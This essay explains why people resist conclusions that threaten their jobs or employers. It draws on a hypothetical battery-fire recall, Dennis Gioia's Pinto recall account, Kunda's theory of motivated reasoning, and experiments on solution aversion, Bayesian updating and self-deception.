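# Why people resist conclusions that threaten their career or their organisation

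## What does it mean to resist a conclusion because it would cost you?

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they seek, judge or remember evidence. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes psychologists' reports of it in disputes over gun control, climate change, capital punishment and video games. A job can create such a wish, because accepting some conclusions would mean that a person loses money or position, or that their employer loses its business. Critics have long accused professions and industries of rejecting arguments for this reason. They now say the same of AI researchers and companies that oppose limits on capabilities research, which is work to make AI systems able to do more rather than to make them safer. The accusation is hard to check because people also reject unwelcome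 arguments for other reasons, some of them good.

Suppose an engineer helped design the cells for a company that sells home solar batteries. A colleague from the test laboratory gives her a file showing that eleven of the 40,000 batteries in use have caught fire, and that the laboratory has twice produced the same failure in bench tests. If the fault lies in the cell, the company will have to recall every unit and may not survive. She reads the file over a weekend and notices that seven of the eleven owners had fitted an unapproved charger and that the bench tests ran hotter than most garages. On Monday she tells her manager that the evidence does not show a fault in the cell, and she argues against a recall.

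Everything she noticed may be correct. Her conclusion is convenient, meaning that accepting it spares her and her employer a loss, but convenient conclusions can be true. She also has a conflict of interest, because customers rely on her for a sound judgement about safety and she stands to lose from one of the possible answers. The conflict comes from her position and doesn't show how she reasoned. She had it before she opened the file, and she would still have had it if she had asked for a recall that afternoon.

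Motivated reasoning, by contrast, describes how the engineer thinks. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to reach the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. A person can have both. The engineer may badly want to know whether the cell is faulty, because people could die, and also badly want the answer to be no. Hutmacher and colleagues note that most researchers reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the directional goal is stronger, and this report uses it that way from here on.

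How she responds to the chargers could depend on which of the two goals she has. If she wanted only to be right, she would ask what share of owners with healthy batteries had used the same unapproved charger. If that share were also about seven in eleven, the charger would not explain the failures. If she wanted the cell to be sound, she might stop looking once she had found the charger. She would still need to find it, because in Kunda's theory people believe what they want to only as far as they can justify it to themselves.

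Self-deception is a looser term, with a strict sense and a weaker one. In the strict sense, the engineer knows that the cell is faulty and somehow gets herself to believe that it is not. Philosophers have long argued about whether this is possible. In the weaker sense, she ends up with a false belief because she wanted it to be true, without noticing that the wish influenced her. This report needs only the weaker sense, which overlaps with motivated reasoning, though motivated reasoning can also lead to a true belief. Solution aversion, a related term, means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy it seems to require. The engineer would show it if she accepted the same file when the remedy was a warning label.

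### Sinclair's remark

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Upton Sinclair, the novelist and long-time socialist who ran for governor of California as a Democrat in 1934. He recalled telling his audiences, "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..." O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the sentence to page 16 of the San Francisco Chronicle of 11 December 1934. Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* cites the Oakland Tribune of the same day. Both newspapers took it from *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked*, which Sinclair wrote in three weeks after his defeat that November. More than fifty newspapers serialised the book, according to Gregory (1994). WIST (2020), an online collection of quotations, places the line in chapter 20. Later writers, including Paul Krugman, sometimes credited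 H. L. Mencken, but Quote Investigator found no support for that.

The idea is older than Sinclair's version. In 1893 the populist politician William Jennings Bryan wrote that it was useless to argue with a man whose opinion rested on a "pecuniary interest", and that one could only outvote him. In 1922 the English author C. E. M. Joad had a character complain that no parson will admit an agnostic's arguments, because his salary depends on resisting them. Joad's parson may see the force of an argument and decline to admit it, whereas Sinclair's man fails to understand it. People often quote Sinclair when they mean that someone understands an argument but won't admit it.

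Sinclair was campaigning on a plan to put the unemployed to work in state-run cooperatives, and his remark about salaries also gave him a reason to discount his critics. But Gregory records that orthodox Socialists, like mainstream economists, called the plan unworkable, and it is hard to see how the Socialists' salaries depended on their not understanding it.

### What a conclusion can cost

Sinclair named salary, but the engineer has other things to lose. She may hold shares that a recall would make worthless. She has spent ten years on one type of cell, and if the industry drops it, much of what she knows will lose its value. Colleagues may dismiss her as an alarmist, and some of the people she works beside, to whom she feels loyal, would lose their jobs. She also took the work because she thought that storing solar power was a good thing to do with her life, and if she accepts what is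 in the file, she has to accept that she has been putting fire hazards in people's homes.

Psychologists disagree about whether material gain can drive motivated reasoning by itself. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one view in which it can and another, which they take from Carpenter (2019), in which it does so only to the extent that it affects how a person sees herself. A coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy may resist the claim because she enjoys coffee or because she sees herself as a coffee drinker. If Carpenter is right, buying out the engineer's shares would do little to reduce her resistance, because she would still be the person who designed the cell.

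Dennis Gioia was once in a situation close to hers, which he describes in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992). As a business student, he railed in class against the conduct of companies. He then joined Ford in 1972 with a degree in engineering science and an MBA. The pay was great, he writes, and the rewards of succeeding in a big corporation proved "unexpectedly seductive". As regulators and critics put pressure on the industry, people at Ford came to think in terms of "we" and "them". By 1973 he was coordinating Ford's recalls.

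Gioia then began to receive reports of Pintos, Ford's new small car, burning after slow rear-end collisions. He saw one of the burnt cars at a depot, felt revulsion, and brought the case to his department for review. Everyone, including him, voted against a recall. The office later learned of crash tests from before the launch in which eight of eleven cars had suffered potentially catastrophic fuel tank ruptures. The other three had all been modified to protect the tank. The staff compared the Pinto with rival small cars and found that they all did badly and the Pinto did worst, though not by a dramatic margin. Gioia and his colleagues again voted against a recall.

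### Four other explanations

If the engineer is reasoning towards the answer she wants, she believes the cell is sound, says so to anyone who asks, keeps one of the batteries in her own garage and holds on to her shares. But if all we know is that she argued against the recall on Monday, at least four other explanations are also possible.

She may be making a strategic statement, a claim that the speaker does not believe but makes for its effect on others. In that case she thinks the cell is faulty but tells her manager and the public that it is not. At home she disconnects the battery, and she sells her shares as soon as the law and the company's rules let her. Messages from inside Boeing offer a limited illustration of such a gap. In February 2018, eight months before the first of two fatal crashes of the 737 Max, one employee asked another, "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator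 trained aircraft? I wouldn't." The colleague answered "No", Business Insider reported. Boeing at the time opposed any requirement for Max pilots to train in a simulator, and according to Fortune (2020) it reversed that position only days before the messages came out. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Boeing messages say 737 Max was ‘designed by clowns’* (2020) makes clear that the exchange was about faulty simulators, and the American aviation regulator said that the messages pointed to no safety risk it had not already identified. As far as anyone has shown, the employees who wrote the messages also did not set the company's position, so the difference between that position and their beliefs need not mean that anyone lied.

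Selection means that people end up in jobs that fit views they already held. On this account, the engineer thought this type of cell was safe when she was a student, which is partly why she applied, and classmates who thought it was dangerous went elsewhere. She believes it is safe, says so, and has had one in her garage for years. A survey would find that battery engineers worry less about battery fires than other engineers, even though the job had changed nobody's mind. Selection cannot explain Gioia's case, because by his own account he disapproved of companies like Ford when he went to work there.

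Prior beliefs or expertise could lead the engineer to say and do the same things even if the conclusion didn't threaten her. She has read hundreds of failure reports, and most of the fires in them came from bad installation, so she is entitled to look harder at a file that blames the cell than at one that blames the charger. This is the oldest objection to research on motivated reasoning. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted every apparent demonstration of it as the ordinary effect of what people already believed. The two explanations are still hard to separate because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. In an experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people both whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of a fictitious study, revealing its results to only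 some of them. Belief and preference each contributed to the bias in the ratings. Prior beliefs also justify extra scrutiny only if the person formed them honestly. If the company has always investigated the charger first because blaming it does the company less harm, that habit has skewed the reports on which the engineer bases her beliefs.

Gioia thinks he voted as he did because his job had given him a "script", a mental template for what a recallable defect looks like. The Pinto reports were few and resembled the many others he dismissed every day, so he overlooked them. He denies that he sold out, but concedes that readers may find this account somewhat self-serving. It does reflect better on him than selling out would.

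Finally, the engineer may accept the file completely and still oppose the recall because she refuses to bear the cost alone. Her competitors sell much the same cell. If her company recalls its batteries and goes under, customers will buy theirs, and about as many garages will burn. Suppose that stopping costs her *c*, and that she values the harm prevented at *d* if only her company stops and at *D* if the whole industry stops. Whenever *d* < *c* < *D*, she has reason to refuse to stop alone and to support a rule that binds every company, including hers. She believes the cell is dangerous and will say so if her employer lets her. She spends her own money on moving the battery out of the house. She rejects the step from "this is dangerous" to "so we should stop, whatever the others do", and an observer who hears only that she opposed the recall will easily mistake this for denial of the danger.

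### How to tell them apart

These explanations all predict what the engineer says on Monday, but they differ on what would change it. Researchers can therefore test them by varying one thing at a time: who has the stake, the reward for a right answer, who is listening, whose house is at risk, and when the question is asked.

| Explanation | A lottery decides who holds the stake | She earns money for an accurate forecast | Private against public statements | Choices with her own money and home | Before, during and after the job |
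|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Belief moves towards the stake | Bias shrinks, perhaps only in part | They match | She acts as if the cell is safe | Belief shifts once she has a stake |
| Strategic statement | Only public words move | Forecast turns honest if it stays confidential | They differ | She protects herself | Public words change once she has nothing to lose |
| Selection | No movement | No change | They match | She acts as if the cell is safe | She held the belief before she applied |
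| Prior beliefs or expertise | No movement | No change | They match | She acts as if the cell is safe | Belief follows training and new evidence |
| Refusal to bear the cost alone | Belief stays; willingness to act falls | No change | They match, if she is free to speak | She protects herself | She acts once others agree to |

Random assignment helps most because it rules out both selection and prior beliefs as explanations. If a lottery decides who has a stake in a conclusion, the people with a stake and the people without one will, on average, have held the same beliefs beforehand. But no company assigns careers by lottery. Experimenters can randomise which side of a dispute a person argues for, or a modest payment, and somebody then has to judge how far the result applies to a person who has a mortgage and ten years of work at stake.

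Paying people for accuracy requires a question whose answer will become known, such as how many of the 40,000 batteries will catch fire in the next twelve months. Hutmacher and colleagues report that such incentives reduce motivated reasoning to a certain degree. But a bias that remains despite payment may still have started because the person wanted something to be true. In experiments by Tetlock that Kunda reviews, telling people that they would have to justify their judgements improved those judgements only if he told them before they saw the evidence. The engineer read her file last weekend, so an offer of money on Monday may come too late to correct her judgement.

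Private statements and personal choices are good evidence of whether someone is lying about a belief, but poor evidence of why they hold it. Gioia owned a Pinto the whole time he was handling the fire reports, and he sold it to his sister. He probably wouldn't have done either if he had secretly thought the car was very dangerous. But he would have done the same whether ambition, loyalty or an honest reading of thin evidence had persuaded him that it was safe. A choice also reveals a belief only if the person saw the connection between them. Owning the company's shares is weaker evidence than owning its car, because employees often cannot sell their shares when they want to.

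The remaining evidence is change within one person over time, which a single survey misses. Gioia writes that before Ford he would have argued strongly for a recall, that while he was there he felt no strong obligation to recall the car, and that he now teaches that Ford had such an obligation. His view changed back only years after Ford stopped paying him. He left in 1975, later began teaching the case to MBA students with himself as its subject, and for several years after that was still convinced that he had voted correctly. He was also reconstructing his earlier views from memory about two decades later, and the job had taught him things about recalls that he could not have known as a student. A researcher who had interviewed him a year after he left would probably have found no change, and might have concluded that Ford had nothing to do with what he believed.

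## How do people reason their way to a convenient conclusion?

Gioia may be right that he did not sell out, but he may still have voted against the recall partly because it suited him. Kunda's 1990 theory explains how both could be true. She argues that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational and look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but that their wish affects how they search for it.

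If the engineer with the file on the battery fires wants the cell to be sound, that wish affects what comes to mind as she reads. She remembers earlier fires that turned out to be the installer's fault, and the rule that a handful of cases proves little. She may also form new beliefs from old ones, for instance that owners who buy cheap chargers probably keep their batteries in hot garages too. Then she checks whether her case is coherent. If it is, she concludes that the cell is sound and feels that she followed the evidence. If it isn't, she has to accept the bad news. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows. Had she wanted to prove the cell faulty, she might have remembered that a supplier changed a component two years ago, and that a failure the laboratory can produce twice is rarely an accident.

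The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues had proposed a somewhat different model. As Kunda describes it, people with different wishes reason through much the same steps but stop at different points. The engineer would work down the usual list of causes and stop at the charger. Kunda accepts that this can happen but thinks the wish can also change which beliefs and rules people consider at all. Making the engineer read on would help if Kruglanski is right, but if Kunda is right, more reading could give her more reasons to blame the charger.

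Some of the evidence for a biased search comes from memory experiments that Kunda ran with Sanitioso and Fong. They led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When asked for memories of their own behaviour, people who now valued introversion came up with more introverted memories, and in a second study they came up with them faster. But they could revise their view of themselves only so far. Extraverts who had learned to admire introversion still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did.

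An experiment by Klein and Kunda (1989) somewhat resembles judging a product or a colleague. Participants expected to play a history trivia game and saw a sample of another player's answers, all of them correct. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to expect him as either a partner or an opponent. Those who expected a partner rated him better at history than those who expected an opponent did. The second group still rated him above average, but they thought that the average student was good at the game and that luck mattered a lot, two beliefs that make a perfect score less impressive.

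People also seem to need some information they can use to justify the conclusion they want. In most studies of this kind, participants like a person more when they expect to date them. Omoto and Borgida (1988) did not find this among white men who expected to date a white woman. The men had learned little about her except her tastes in food, colours and the like, and Kunda suggests that they therefore had nothing to justify a higher opinion of her. Gilovich (1983) found a similar pattern in sports fans. Supporters of a losing team recovered their faith in it when someone pointed out a fluke in the game, but without a fluke they lost some faith. By this reasoning, an engineer could justify the answer she wants more easily from a long, messy file than from a single clear test result.

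People's wishes can also affect which statistical rules they use. Sanitioso and Kunda asked people how many athletic contests they would need to watch before predicting the final rankings. Only those who expected watching to take a lot of effort believed that several contests would predict the rankings much better than one, a convenient belief because it meant they could stop after a few. Kunda concedes that these participants may simply have thought harder about the problem, and that most of the evidence for her proposed mechanism is indirect, because researchers usually infer the biased search from the judgements it produces.

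### Harder tests for unwelcome evidence

In a 1987 study, Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ in this way. The difference among the women appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. So the people who doubted the article were the ones who would suffer if it was true. Prior beliefs alone can't easily explain this, because the men presumably had the same general beliefs about caffeine as the women. However, Kunda could not assign people to be coffee drinkers, and a woman who has drunk six cups a day for years without trouble has some evidence about the risk to women that a man doesn't have.

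Sherman and Kunda (1989) reversed the finding to see whether the criticism would reverse too. Participants read a detailed account of a study in which caffeine either helped a serious disease to progress or slowed it down. Heavy consumers were less persuaded when caffeine made the disease worse, and light consumers were less persuaded when it slowed the disease. Readers with an unwelcome result listed fewer methodological strengths when asked to name them. They also gave lower ratings to specific features, such as sample size, the reliability of patients' self-reports, and the research institution's standing. They still recognised which parts of the study were strong and which were weak, but they thought the strong parts were less strong than other readers did.

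In studies from the 1980s that Kunda reviews, students took a laboratory test for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Those who appeared to have the deficiency rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those who appeared not to have it. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez had participants test their own saliva with a paper strip that never changed colour. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they were at risk. Those who believed it meant they were at risk took longer to decide that the test was finished, were more likely to test themselves again, and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

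Each of those extra checks is reasonable, but making them only after bad news distorts the outcome. Suppose the engineer's bench test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the cell is sound or faulty, and errors are independent between runs. She accepts a pass immediately, but after a failure she runs the test once more and accepts the second result. Even if she runs every test correctly and records every result honestly, a faulty cell now passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly double the rate for a single test, while a sound cell fails only 1% of the time.

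Resistance can also improve reasoning, as Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan showed in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). In the usual version of that task, people see four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, and must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone, and typically only about one in ten gets it right. Dawson and her colleagues replaced the letters and numbers with a personality trait and an early death. For some participants the rule, if true, implied that they would die young. These participants solved the problem far more often than people for whom the rule was harmless, apparently because they looked for the case that would refute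 it.

The engineer may therefore be doing her best work when she examines the chargers. To tell whether wishful thinking has biased her, a colleague would need to know how she treats a file that indicates the cell was not at fault.

### Past choices and self-image

Cognitive dissonance theory offers one explanation of why people want to reach a convenient conclusion. In Leon Festinger's original 1957 version, two beliefs that clash produce an unpleasant state, which people relieve by changing one of them. In the classic experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do a dull task, then paid some of them either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next participant that it was fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students paid one dollar rated the task at 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid twenty dollars and −0.45 for those who had not told the story. The usual explanation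 is that twenty dollars was reason enough to lie, so those students had no need to believe what they had said. If that carries over to careers, someone whose salary fully explains why they do the work may have less need to believe in it than someone who accepted modest pay.

By 1990 most researchers had come to think that a clash between beliefs was not enough to cause dissonance. Kunda reports that it arises when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, so that their action suggests they are bad or foolish. Steele and Liu (1983) found that people stopped changing their attitudes if they had another way to feel good about themselves. Kunda concludes that the motive in these experiments is a directional goal, the wish not to be a fool.

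Daryl Bem suggested that people need no motive to change their attitudes, because they might work out what they think by observing what they do, as an outsider would. Two findings count against this as a full explanation. People who took a tranquilliser did not change their attitudes, and people who could blame their unease on something else, such as a pill, changed theirs less. If people were only observing their own behaviour, their unease should not have mattered.

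Cognitive dissonance fits one part of Gioia's story better than concern for his salary does. He kept defending his votes for years after he left Ford, when he no longer had a job there to protect. But he had cast them freely, and if they were wrong, they still reflected badly on him.

However, the evidence for dissonance has weakened recently. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a replication across 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote on a neutral subject. But they moved about as far when they had little choice about writing it as when they felt free to refuse. So arguing for something may change what people think without the threat to self-image that the revised theory requires. Kunda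 had also noticed that the shifts tend to be small. In one of the older experiments, people who endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, but they remained opposed.

### Disliking the remedy

Another motive is solution aversion, in which people doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies of Americans' political beliefs. In the first, which established the pattern they wanted to explain, 60% of Republicans agreed with the science of climate change, against 80.85% of Democrats (figures from the paper, as quoted in the 2014 blog post *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning*). Republicans also expected the usual remedies to do more damage to the economy, and people who expected such damage tended to be more sceptical of the science. Either belief could cause the other, since people who doubt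 that a problem exists have little reason to think that solving it is worth the money.

In the second study, participants read about climate science together with a policy response that was either friendly to the free market or a form of government regulation. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the science when the policy was market-friendly, compared with 22% when it was regulation. The third study looked at the health effects of pollution and measured belief in free markets instead of party membership. Strong believers in free markets accepted the science more readily when it came with a market-friendly remedy.

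The fourth study tested whether liberals do the same thing when the problem is violence by home intruders. Supporters of gun control rated the problem as more severe when the proposed response suited their views on guns than when it didn't. Supporters of gun rights leaned the other way, though the quoted passage gives only the direction of their difference.

The experimenters chose the remedy, so these results don't depend on Republicans and Democrats having read different things about the climate beforehand. But a Republican who reads a call for regulation may infer that the author is a political opponent and trust the author's science less, even without wanting it to be wrong. Some participants may also have used the question about science to express a view of the policy. Campbell and Kay wanted larger samples and more specific methods, according to Duke Today (2014).

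An experiment during the pandemic gives partial support. In *Not My Pandemic*, a study of 438 Americans, conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the material they were shown stressed government regulation. This is close to a conceptual replication of the second study. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the material stressed market solutions, but opposing a policy is different from doubting that the disease is dangerous. In both projects, the remedy conflicted with participants' politics, but none of them stood to lose a job. Applying the result to an engineer who faces a recall assumes that a threat to someone's livelihood has the same effect.

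### The same pattern without a motive

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one with evidence that it deterred crime and the other with evidence that it did not. People found fault with whichever study contradicted them, complaining that its sample was too small or that it failed to control for something important. By the end, the two groups disagreed more than they had at the start. Someone who didn't care which conclusion was true could have judged the studies in much the same way, although the result looks like motivated reasoning and researchers have often treated it as a model case.

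Suppose researchers report that a chemical causes harm. Before seeing the result, all readers agree that the study has a 0.5 probability of being sound. A sound study gives the correct result, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. One reader already thought harm likely, with probability 0.9. For her, the probability that the study was sound and reported harm was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that it was unsound and reported harm was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After seeing the report, she should think the study sound with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64. For a reader who gave harm a probability of only 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 0.17. The two now disagree sharply about the quality of the study, although both have followed Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

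| Probability of harm before the report | Probability that the study is sound, after it | Probability of harm, after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

In the right-hand column, both readers think harm more likely after the report than before it, and the odds have tripled for both. The example therefore doesn't excuse a doubter who reads the study and becomes more doubtful. If a second study of the same kind then reports no harm, the two cancel out and everyone should return to their original belief. The reader who started at 0.9 then gives the study she agrees with a 0.60 probability of being sound, and the other 0.07. So the example can account for the lopsided criticism in the capital punishment experiment, but not for the two camps drifting apart. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that more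 complicated models can produce even this drift, if people also disagree about other things that bear on the evidence.

The doubter can also easily make the mistake of counting her prior belief twice. If she marks the study down to 0.17 because its result surprised her, and then treats that low mark as a fresh reason to give the result little weight, she ends up at about 0.13 instead of 0.25. Someone who wanted the chemical to be safe would probably make this mistake more easily, but a person can make it without preferring either answer.

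Kunda accepted the objection for many individual studies, including the one on capital punishment, but thought it failed for the research as a whole. Random assignment rules it out in cases like the trivia game, and explaining the other cases by prior beliefs would require a separate assumption for each about who believed what beforehand. She also pointed out that all the participants in the capital punishment experiment, including those who disagreed with the first study they saw, moved towards its conclusion before they were shown any criticisms of it.

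### Separating wishes from expectations

The objection has come up again in research on politics. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019) that most studies of climate opinion cannot distinguish people who want a certain answer from people who want to be right but trust different sources. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a similar complaint in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). They pointed out that experimenters usually randomise whether information suits a participant's party, but information that suits the party also tends to fit what its members already believe.

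Researchers can separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of expecting it by studying people who want one thing and expect another. Before the American presidential election of 2016, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay asked 900 people which candidate they wanted to win and which they thought would win. Many expected their own candidate to lose. The researchers then showed participants polling evidence and asked for a new forecast. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) reported that people revised their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had expected. Agreement with expectations had little effect of its own. Researchers cannot assign political loyalties at random, so the two sides may still have differed in how much they trusted polls.

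The middle row of the table describes a reader who thinks harm exactly as likely as not, and who therefore learns nothing about a study's quality from the direction of its result. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler put people in that position. He asked them factual questions on politically charged subjects such as crime and immigration, and had each person give a figure that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. He then sent them a message saying that the true answer was above, or below, that figure. The message was equally likely to come from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and he paid people for judging accurately which it was. Someone following Bayes' rule would put the chance that the source was right at 50% every time, but participants gave more credence to messages that suited their party.

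This is about the strongest evidence that wishes matter beyond prior beliefs, but it depends on participants having stated their true midpoint. A participant who gives a more moderate figure than she believes will find partisan messages more credible even without a motive to believe them.

The same problem of prior beliefs affects the popular claim that people use their intelligence to protect their side. Dan Kahan and colleagues drew this conclusion about skill with numbers in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread. For some people the figures concerned a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately than others. They also read the handgun table more accurately, but mainly when the correct answer suited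 their politics, so the most numerate partisans disagreed the most.

It would be unsafe to assume that engineers or scientists are more prone to motivated reasoning because they are good at arguing. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning in general, but not that it was worse among numerate people. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021), which had a much larger sample, offered at most weak support for the idea that numeracy makes it worse. There is no comparable evidence that skill protects people from motivated reasoning, either.

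### Good news and bad news

If people reason towards what they want, we might expect them to learn more from good news than from bad, but the evidence for this is disputed. In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011), Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, told them how common each one was, and asked them to estimate again. People changed their estimates more when the true rate was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. But in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016), Shah and colleagues used simulations to show that the method can produce this pattern even when people are not optimistic, because it classifies news as good or bad without allowing properly for how an individual's risk differs from the average.

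Economists have tested whether people respond differently to good and bad news in experiments where the correct update can be calculated, and their results conflict. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), Eil and Rao told people how they ranked for intelligence or looks. Participants came close to Bayes' rule when the news was good and responded less predictably when it was bad. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), Alexander Coutts compared news about people's own abilities, news about money and news that gave them no reason to hope for either answer. He found lopsided updating in all three cases, including the last. Kai Barron's *Belief Updating* (2021) looked only at news about money and found no asymmetry.

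In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler also tried his design on good and bad news that had no connection with politics or the participant, such as facts about cancer survival and infant mortality. People trusted the good news no more than the bad. His sample of over 1,500 people was large enough to rule out an effect even a third as big as the one he had found for politics.

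### Which wishes matter?

The contrast between Thaler's two results fits Carpenter's view that self-image is what matters, and so does Barron's result. Money won or lost in a laboratory is little evidence of what someone is like. A salary is harder to classify, because people get more from a job than pay.

Hutmacher and colleagues, however, treat the question as open. They point to experiments by Palminteri and others in which people showed a similar bias while learning which of several abstract options paid best, a task unrelated to their identity. As the experimenters themselves say, it is unknown whether the same process lies behind this bias and a dispute about climate change.

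Even if identity is what matters, researchers have to decide which part of it to measure. Some distinguish surface attitudes, such as a view on one policy, from attitude roots, the broader worldview or loyalty beneath them. The engineer's opinion of this cell would be a surface attitude, and her belief that clean technology does more good than harm might be a root. Roots can explain why the same people resist several conclusions that seem unconnected. For example, the engineer might also play down reports of pollution from lithium mines, even though her company has no part in them.

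But roots predict individuals badly. Many conservatives support strong climate policies, and Hutmacher and colleagues warn that a researcher who looks only at political identity will misjudge the direction of a person's bias. Someone who tried to infer a battery engineer's wishes from her profession would make the same mistake. Her colleague may have warned about this cell for years and may want the file to show that he was right.

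It is also unclear which wish prevails when a person wants a particular answer but also badly wants to be right. The usual assumption is that the wish to be right prevails as the stakes rise. Kunda suspected that higher stakes might sometimes have the opposite effect, because someone who faces serious consequences for a mistake thinks harder and can find better arguments for the answer they were hoping for. In 1990 she could find no serious attempt to test this.

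## Why would a comfortable false belief be worth having, for one person or a whole organisation?

Believing that a battery is safe doesn't stop it from catching fire, and people who act on a false belief do worse on average than people who know the truth. Economists usually explain the appeal of false beliefs by noting that beliefs affect feelings as well as decisions. If the engineer expects the company to fail, she will spend months dreading it before she finds out what happens. Economists use the term anticipatory utility for the pleasure or dread that people feel now about what they expect later. When the dread is bad enough, relieving it with a false belief can be worth the poor decisions that follow.

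George Akerlof and William Dickens made an early version of this argument in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They imagined workers in a dangerous job who dislike being afraid and at first can do nothing about the danger. The workers have some choice over what they believe, for instance because they can choose whom to listen to, and some persuade themselves that the job is safe. When safety equipment that is worth its price later comes on the market, those workers still believe the job is safe and don't buy it.

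A made-up example shows when denial would be worthwhile. Suppose a worker has a 5% chance of an accident that would cost her 1,000, and equipment costing 40 would prevent it. Accidents cost her 50 on average, so if she knows the risk, she buys the equipment and ends up 10 better off on average. If she has convinced herself the risk is only 3%, she thinks accidents cost her 30 on average, so she doesn't buy it and forgoes that 10. Denial was therefore worthwhile only if it spared her more than 10 worth of worry before the equipment became available.

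If she had talked the risk down only to 4.5%, she would still have bought the equipment and lost nothing by her false belief. Once her estimate falls below 4%, she doesn't buy it, and she loses 10 whether she puts the risk at 3% or at zero. If the equipment cost 10 instead of 40, she would lose 40 by going without it, and only a very anxious worker would be better off in denial.

On this account, people are most likely to deceive themselves when they can do little with the truth, as is the case for many employees. If a junior member of the battery company's staff decides that the cell is sound, her belief won't affect whether the recall goes ahead, so it does her almost no harm. But the account doesn't settle Kunda's question of whether high stakes make people more accurate. If the accident would cost 2,000, a worker who went without the equipment would lose 60 on average instead of 10, but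 she would also have more to dread. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring the equipment could make such workers better off, since it would protect them while letting them keep their comfortable belief.

There is some evidence that a stake in an outcome can change what people expect. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes an experiment in which Mayraz (2011) made some people buyers and others sellers at a future price, then paid them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions depended on whether a high or low price would make them money. This is hard to reconcile with Barron's finding that people responded even-handedly to good and bad news about money. Perhaps hope influences a guess about a future price more than it influences a calculation from odds the experimenter has given.

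People also avoid news they expect to dislike. Bénabou cites evidence that investors check their holdings online much more often when share prices are rising than when they are falling. Many people refuse tests for HIV or for genes linked to cancer, even when the test is anonymous and everyone in the country has health insurance. Anxiety is a natural explanation, because knowing the result would help them make better decisions.

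### Believing in order to persuade

A false belief can also be useful because of its effect on other people. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who believes what she says doesn't have to hide her nerves or keep two versions of the story in her head. If the truth comes out, she can honestly call it a mistake, and people punish mistakes less harshly than lies.

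In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested whether people deceive themselves to become better at persuading others. In two experiments, a total of 688 participants took a difficult test. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately how they had done, before trying to persuade anyone, those participants were more overconfident than the rest. The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, and those whose confidence rose because of it were more persuasive afterwards.

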